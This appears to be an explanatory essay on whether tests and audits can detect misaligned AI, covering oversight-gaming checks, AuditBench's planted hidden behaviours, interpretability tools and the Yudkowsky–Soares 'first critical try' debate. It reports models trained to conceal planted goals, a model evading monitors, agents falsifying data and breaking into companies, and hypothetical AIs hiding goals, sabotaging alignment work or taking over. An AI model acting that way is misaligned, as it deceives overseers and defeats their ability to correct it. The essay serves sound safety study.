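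OpenAI also checks whether a model's awareness of being tested seems to have influenced its behavior. A second model reads the tested model's reasoning for signs of what OpenAI calls "oversight gaming". This means that the tested model acts on its thoughts about how people will grade or monitor it, and so undermines what the test is meant to measure. OpenAI says testers can treat results in which a model reasons about its grading much like results from a test whose answers the model saw in training. But a model's written reasoning does not prove what caused its decision, so the check can miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

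### Finding a goal that researchers planted

Researchers who plant a goal themselves know the right answer, so they can measure how often auditors miss it.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from the systems that rate AI answers during training, including by exploiting those systems' errors. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

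Those three teams had much more access than many outside testers do. Apollo, for comparison, could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing.

A test with four teams and one model can't establish a general success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to investigate. Each is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. At first, the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using an easier and a harder method. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, one for each combination of planting method and training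 against confession.

The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right, and repeated it 16 times for each model and set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another AI model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Through conversation alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64.

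The results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With documents, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits. It helped much less when they used demonstrations, and most of the benefit disappeared if the models had also been through the harder training against confessing.

A goal that arises by itself is probably more like the habits planted through demonstrations than those planted through documents, because it would grow out of rewards for behaviour across many tasks, not from a written description. It might also be broader than the planted habits, which often showed up in ordinary answers. If so, the 80 percent figure is too optimistic for real audits.

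However, the models with planted behaviors confessed freely until researchers trained them not to, and developers don't deliberately train ordinary models that way. A naturally misaligned model of today's ability might therefore be easier to catch than the hardest models in AuditBench. An auditor stronger than Haiku 4.5 might also catch more, though a target stronger than Llama might be harder to catch.

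These success rates can serve as the detection rate in the earlier calculation. With a 20 percent starting chance of misalignment, a clean result lowers it to about 14 percent if the audit catches 35.5 percent of misaligned models, and to about 9.5 percent if it catches 58 percent. Real audits are likely to be less reassuring. All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would suspect a harmless model, and auditors of a real model don't know whether there is anything to find.

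### Looking inside the model

When a model lies, its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, might still contain evidence of the truth. Interpretability researchers try to read these numbers with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break them down into features that people can often recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Another tool, an activation oracle, is a second model that describes the activations in words. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its activations that should make it more honest, then watch how its answers change.

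Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent five tools of this kind. On models that had learned from documents and had only the easier training against confessing, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from demonstrations, it stayed at about 34 percent. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any kind of model. Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent.

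These results may reflect the agent's limits as much as the tools'. Some tools produced accurate clues that the agent did not use well. It might rarely use a tool, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Skilled people may do better. In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams used sparse autoencoders, among other methods, to find the hidden goal.

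Developers still can't rely heavily on evidence from a model's internals when they argue that it is safe. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in its replays mainly from the model's written reasoning, and is still investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations. It has reason to do so, because in its tests Astra revealed less about misbehaviour in its reasoning than earlier models did and could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

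Reading activations would help most when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention this in its output, which is the case behavioural tests handle worst. But researchers need examples of misaligned goals to check their tools, and they planted most of the available ones themselves. A tool that reliably finds a goal learned from documents could miss one that formed in another way.

### Anthropic's ratings of alignment risk

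Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. The risk could be higher even if Opus 5.5's goals are no worse, because a more capable model could do more damage with the same goals or hide them better.

A rating like this combines test results with judgement, so outsiders can't check it against a measured rate of misbehaviour. The judgement can depend on both a clean assessment and the claim that the model could not have hidden its goals, as in Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6.

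In 2026, tests caught models attacking outsiders, evading restrictions and falsifying data, and the results kept one model off the market. These findings give developers good reason to expect that a model with an open tendency to misbehave will show it in some test, if someone thinks to build the right one.

The claim that a model could not have hidden its goals has much weaker support, because those tests provide little evidence about tendencies that a model would hide. AuditBench comes closer to measuring this because it uses models that had learned not to confess. Even with its best tool, the auditor missed the planted behaviour in two out of five audits.

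## The objection that the decisive case cannot be tested in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares think the most important case would remain untested even if a better auditor than the one in AuditBench found nearly every planted goal. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They describe a gap between a "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, and an "after", when it could do both. They write, in a passage quoted in Adler's review of the book, that people can test their ideas only before the gap, but that the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

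*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. Someone who is thinking of giving a co-worker named Bob control of the country could first make him mock dictator of his town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so good behavior would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

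Bob may be biding his time, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, or he may not have thought of the plan yet, like the AI in Bostrom's electrode story.

### The argument as a list of claims

1. People will build AI that could kill everyone if it tried. (Empirical: this is a forecast of how capable AI will become and how well people could defend themselves.)
2. If such an AI tries, nobody gets to correct the mistake. (This follows from the first claim.)
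3. Every test that people are sure to survive therefore takes place before AI has that power. (This follows from the second.)
4. An AI with a real chance of taking over differs from any AI in a test, in ways that affect its behaviour. (Empirical.)
5. Nobody has a theory of AI minds good enough to predict the effect of those differences. (Empirical, and true only until someone develops one.)
6. Without such a theory, methods that worked in tests will probably fail in the new conditions. (Empirical: Yudkowsky and Soares support it with the history of space probes and nuclear reactors.)

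They conclude that AI built with anything like today's methods will probably kill everyone, so nobody should build it yet.

Claims 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, but they establish only that nobody can test the decisive case directly. Engineers sometimes succeed without such a test. Adler points out that a team landing a craft on Mars can only approximate the conditions beforehand. The pessimistic conclusion depends on the four empirical claims, several of which critics have questioned. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

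The AI researcher Gary Marcus doubts the second of these. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Marcus thinks an AI might defeat humanity but would not inevitably do so. Mowshowitz replies that a large chance of losing is reason enough not to build such an AI. That seems right as an argument about policy, but it doesn't support the certainty in the book's title.

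### The sharp left turn and the first critical try

In 2022, Soares gave a reason for believing claim 6, in an argument he called the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour won't. Yudkowsky's explanation, from the same year, is that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs in any setting, while nothing similarly corrects a goal that matched the developers' wishes during training but differs from them elsewhere.

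MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet and fatty food helped them do it. The taste was a good guide to nutrition until people became intelligent enough to invent junk food. Human intelligence still worked in the new conditions, but what people wanted no longer matched what evolution had selected for.

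In *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Rob Bensinger of MIRI accepts that AI developers have far more control over training than evolution had. He uses evolution to make the narrower point that the link between a training target and the goals of a much smarter mind is complicated. He thinks developers' fixes will look convincing and then fail under pressure, because they correct individual misbehaviours without addressing the cause.

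Yudkowsky's best-known version of this objection is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is capable enough for a failure to kill everyone. Researchers may fail any number of times on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people could eventually solve alignment if they could keep failing and learning. But nobody could retry after a failure with a superintelligence, the way a space agency can after losing a Mars lander.

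### If capability tests were perfect

Suppose a perfectly accurate capability test showed a developer when its next model would be able to take over. The test would not show how the model would behave after that point, because that depends on the model's goals. The developer could then stop, or go ahead with alignment methods that nobody had tried in those conditions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that going ahead would be fatal, the test is useful only if people stop.

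MIRI lists several things that could prevent this. Identifying a system as dangerous doesn't make it safe, and if careful projects halt, careless ones can continue. Governments may lack the will to act even on clear evidence. The more the economy depends on AI, the more it will cost to shut the leading systems down.

Soares therefore gave the companies' 2023 policies only limited credit for naming conditions for a pause. He ranked Anthropic's policy first and OpenAI's second, mainly because Anthropic's seemed to give more weight to the possibility of a much more dangerous model. But he thought none of the policies was close to adequate. He also thought developers who kept scaling with vague conditions for stopping were heading for disaster, though a more dignified one than if they had never acknowledged the problem.

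The British government had asked the companies to identify and address emerging risks. Soares thought this suggested that developers would notice risky behaviour, deal with it and carry on. He thought it likely that anyone who paid close attention would eventually conclude that the whole current approach to AI could not safely reach superintelligence, in which case developers would have to abandon it. He also wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was imposing, so that governments wouldn't have to rely on the companies' own estimates.

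Soares has a separate worry about what happens after a warning, which someone could share without thinking alignment nearly hopeless. In a comment about the value of testing, he wrote that he knew of no workable plan for when people realise that dangerous capabilities have arrived. He expected developers either to keep going, perhaps by training their models until inspection tools no longer showed a problem, or to realise they were in deep trouble, slow down drastically and look for another route. He preferred to set hard limits on capabilities straight away. Tests could help people choose and enforce those limits, but he didn't expect this to be their main use.

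OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 give this worry some support. The company released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cyberattack, and shelved the next model only because of how it behaved. But this is only weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that could defeat humanity, which is a far more dangerous ability than attacking computers.

### A slope instead of a step

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat a gradual change as a single step. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025), he argues that AI has improved continuously, though exponentially, and that it passes the human level in different skills at different times. He adds that people also become more capable as they use AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it.

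In the discussion under his review, Barak reworked the story of Bob. He wrote that there will be many generations of Bobs doing real work, including an intern, a later Bob who manages a team, and perhaps one who is the actual mayor of a town. For disaster to come without warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects failures to grow in size, so if things end badly, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

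A reply that appears to be Yudkowsky's distinguishes between failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer". Alignment methods have to carry over from the first situation to the second, however gradually AI moves between them. Bensinger compares AI to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it is large enough for a coup, and every earlier test was of a general who couldn't have staged one. The objection therefore applies whether takeoff is fast or gradual, and the disaster in the book involves a fairly gradual takeoff.

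A calculation helps to show what gradual progress can and can't do. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that safety methods fail while AI passes through the range in which failure is fatal. Now divide that range into $n$ equal steps, and assume that each carries an equal share of the risk. The chance of failing somewhere is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{n}\right)^n$$

Small steps reduce risk mainly by giving people a chance to learn. If $\epsilon$ is 50 percent, ten steps alone reduce the risk only to 40 percent, and no number of steps reduces it below 39 percent. But if people learn enough at each step to cut the risk of the next one by a fifth, the total falls to about 20 percent.

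Barak expects much of that learning to come earlier, from failures that people survive. The incidents of 2026 fit his prediction, since agents broke into real companies long before any agent could have caused a catastrophe. They also fit his fear that people would explain failures away, as OpenAI's staff did with the first alert when they let the test continue.

Another commenter under Barak's review pointed out that even people who learn from every failure face a final test they can't repeat. They may improve their monitoring each time they catch an AI misbehaving, but if it fails the first time they use it on an AI that can take over, they won't be able to improve it again.

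Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the pessimists' minds, because he suspected that nothing would. One commenter would change their expectations, though probably not their overall view, if models almost never failed at safety tasks within their abilities, such as refusing the right requests and not deleting people's code. The same would happen if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. A second commenter warned against trying to drive failure rates to zero, because developers would then treat any fall in the rate as progress. These answers give Barak's complaint some force. If a high failure rate counts against alignment but a low one hardly counts for it, tests on current models can do little except make pessimists more worried.

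### Studying parts of the problem early

Even if researchers can't test the decisive case in advance, they may be able to study something similar enough to it. One critic of the argument agreed that the conditions before and after are different, but thought they might be similar in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. To show that alignment methods won't work under the new conditions, pessimists need to say which difference would make them fail.

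Yudkowsky and Soares say the decisive case would differ from earlier tests because the AI would see a real opportunity. Researchers could try to recreate this by making a weaker AI believe it had a weapon or an escape route, then training it not to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that this works only on an AI that is "dumb enough to be fooled". Being told about a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. Researchers might instead read an AI's internal state to predict what it would do with a real opportunity, but they would need a theory of how its mind works, and they couldn't test that theory on a superintelligence in advance.

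The supplement illustrates the danger with Newton's laws of motion. Suppose that aliens had promised Earth great wealth for delivering a package to another star, and destruction for failing. Scientists would have had an enormous record of successful predictions from Newton's theory, but it would have failed at speeds near that of light. The only hints would have been small anomalies, such as a slight difference between Mercury's predicted and observed orbits. A regulator would have been right to refuse permission to launch because of Mercury's orbit, even though the refusal would have seemed absurd.

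But Newton's theory was also good enough to get astronauts to the Moon, which nobody had visited before. A theory can carry over to new conditions if they aren't too different from the old ones. Physicists now know how fast a spacecraft has to go before Newton's theory becomes inaccurate. Nobody knows whether superintelligence will be similar enough to current AI for theories tested on current AI to still hold.

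A commenter who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt described a more specific way for early study to fail. Suppose that AIs above a level of ability $X$ can reliably hide bad goals, but that AIs can take over only at a much higher level, $Y$. Researchers could catch and study only AIs below $X$, and would have to rely on what they had learned from them until AIs reached $Y$. If $Y$ were four doublings above $X$ and ability doubled every four months, researchers would have no new examples for those 16 months. They would also see misbehaviour disappear, as they would if alignment had succeeded.

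Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic and broadly agreed that people could study deceptive AIs in advance. He suggested training AIs whose goals conflict, so that they are more likely to take risks or accept deals. Barak doubted that one generation of AIs would wait for a later one to act, since each would have to care only about taking over and identify with its successors. An AI that expected to be replaced by one with different goals might attempt a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success, because it would never get a better chance. The attempt would give people a warning, but it wouldn't show how an AI that was sure of winning would behave.

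### Help from weaker AIs

The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticised the book, hopes that increasingly capable AIs can be aligned in small steps rather than all at once. People and AIs somewhat below the human level would align AIs at the human level, then all of them together would align slightly stronger ones, and so on.

Bensinger expects the chain to fail at the first step. Paraphrasing a conversation with a colleague, he lists four possibilities for an AI assistant slightly better than people. It might be as stumped as they are, make no visible progress, be confidently wrong, or know that helping is against its interests and refuse or sabotage the work. He thinks an AI too limited to notice its own conflicting goals is probably also too limited to solve alignment.

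His list leaves out an assistant that does useful work on parts of the problem that people can check. For example, an AI might find a flaw in a monitoring system that engineers could confirm without trusting the AI. Moderates have good reason to expect this kind of help, but less reason to expect help judging whether a whole alignment plan is sound, which is where a mistake would matter most. Models also did badly in METR's tests of research judgement.

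Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that several superintelligences could keep one another in check. People could try out such an arrangement with weaker AIs, but like any other plan, the version that protects everyone would have to work the first time.

### Stopping before the "after"

All of these proposals assume that someone will eventually build the dangerous AI. If capability tests gave a warning early enough and people stopped, nobody would have to make the first critical try. The before-and-after argument is therefore an objection to relying on tests to show that it is safe to continue, not to using them to decide when to stop, and it makes stopping more important.

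MIRI thinks humanity probably would not survive a wait-and-see approach, because AI is developing fast and nobody can predict where the point of no return lies. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and no one can see which rung is the top. Barak replies that nothing in people's experience of AI so far suggests such a ladder.

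A plan to detect failure and shut the system down also has to work the first time people need it, as Adler notes. He felt that some plan of this kind ought to make things safer, but he wouldn't want to rely on it with so much at stake. Shutting down well below the dangerous level would be safer, since people could rehearse it and recover from mistakes. But they would have to stop while the evidence of danger was still unclear, which is when Karnofsky expects the fewest people to be convinced.

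MIRI wants governments to prepare an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would find out who has the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored and secure sites, and decide in advance who gives the order to stop. MIRI hopes that people who oppose a ban will support this because it would also help with smaller accidents. MacAskill rejects an immediate worldwide halt, but he too thinks the option of slowing AI down will be extremely valuable. Both sides could therefore support the off switch, which would supply part of the plan that Soares found missing.

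### How far the evidence carries over

In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier took the book to imply that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for any present work to be relevant. Bensinger answered that the book's real claim is that present work is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so sure of that when researchers may have more time and help from much better AI. One reader thought MacAskill had the burden of proof backwards, and that people who want to go ahead should have to show the work will be sufficient.

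Let $t$ be the chance that methods which passed every test before will also work after. If they don't carry over, suppose the AI turns out to be safe by luck 5 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then

$$0.95\,(1-t)$$

At $t = 95$ percent, the risk is a little under 5 percent, within MacAskill's range of 1 to 10 percent for AI takeover. At $t = 5$ percent, it is about 90 percent, close to the estimate of MIRI's leaders, who put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene aggressively. Neither side arrived at its figure this way, but the formula shows how two people can agree on every test result and still give such different estimates of the risk.

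Nobody can measure $t$ for the final gap, but researchers can measure how well good behaviour carries over smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra's restraint, for example, carried over from training to OpenAI's honeypot but not reliably to AISI's supply-chain simulation. A moderate can see this as a failure that people found in time, and check whether the next model does better. A pessimist can answer that restraint is unlikely to carry over to a superintelligence if it doesn't reliably carry over from one cyber test to another, and that even a model that passed both tests would have shown only that its good behaviour carries over a small gap.
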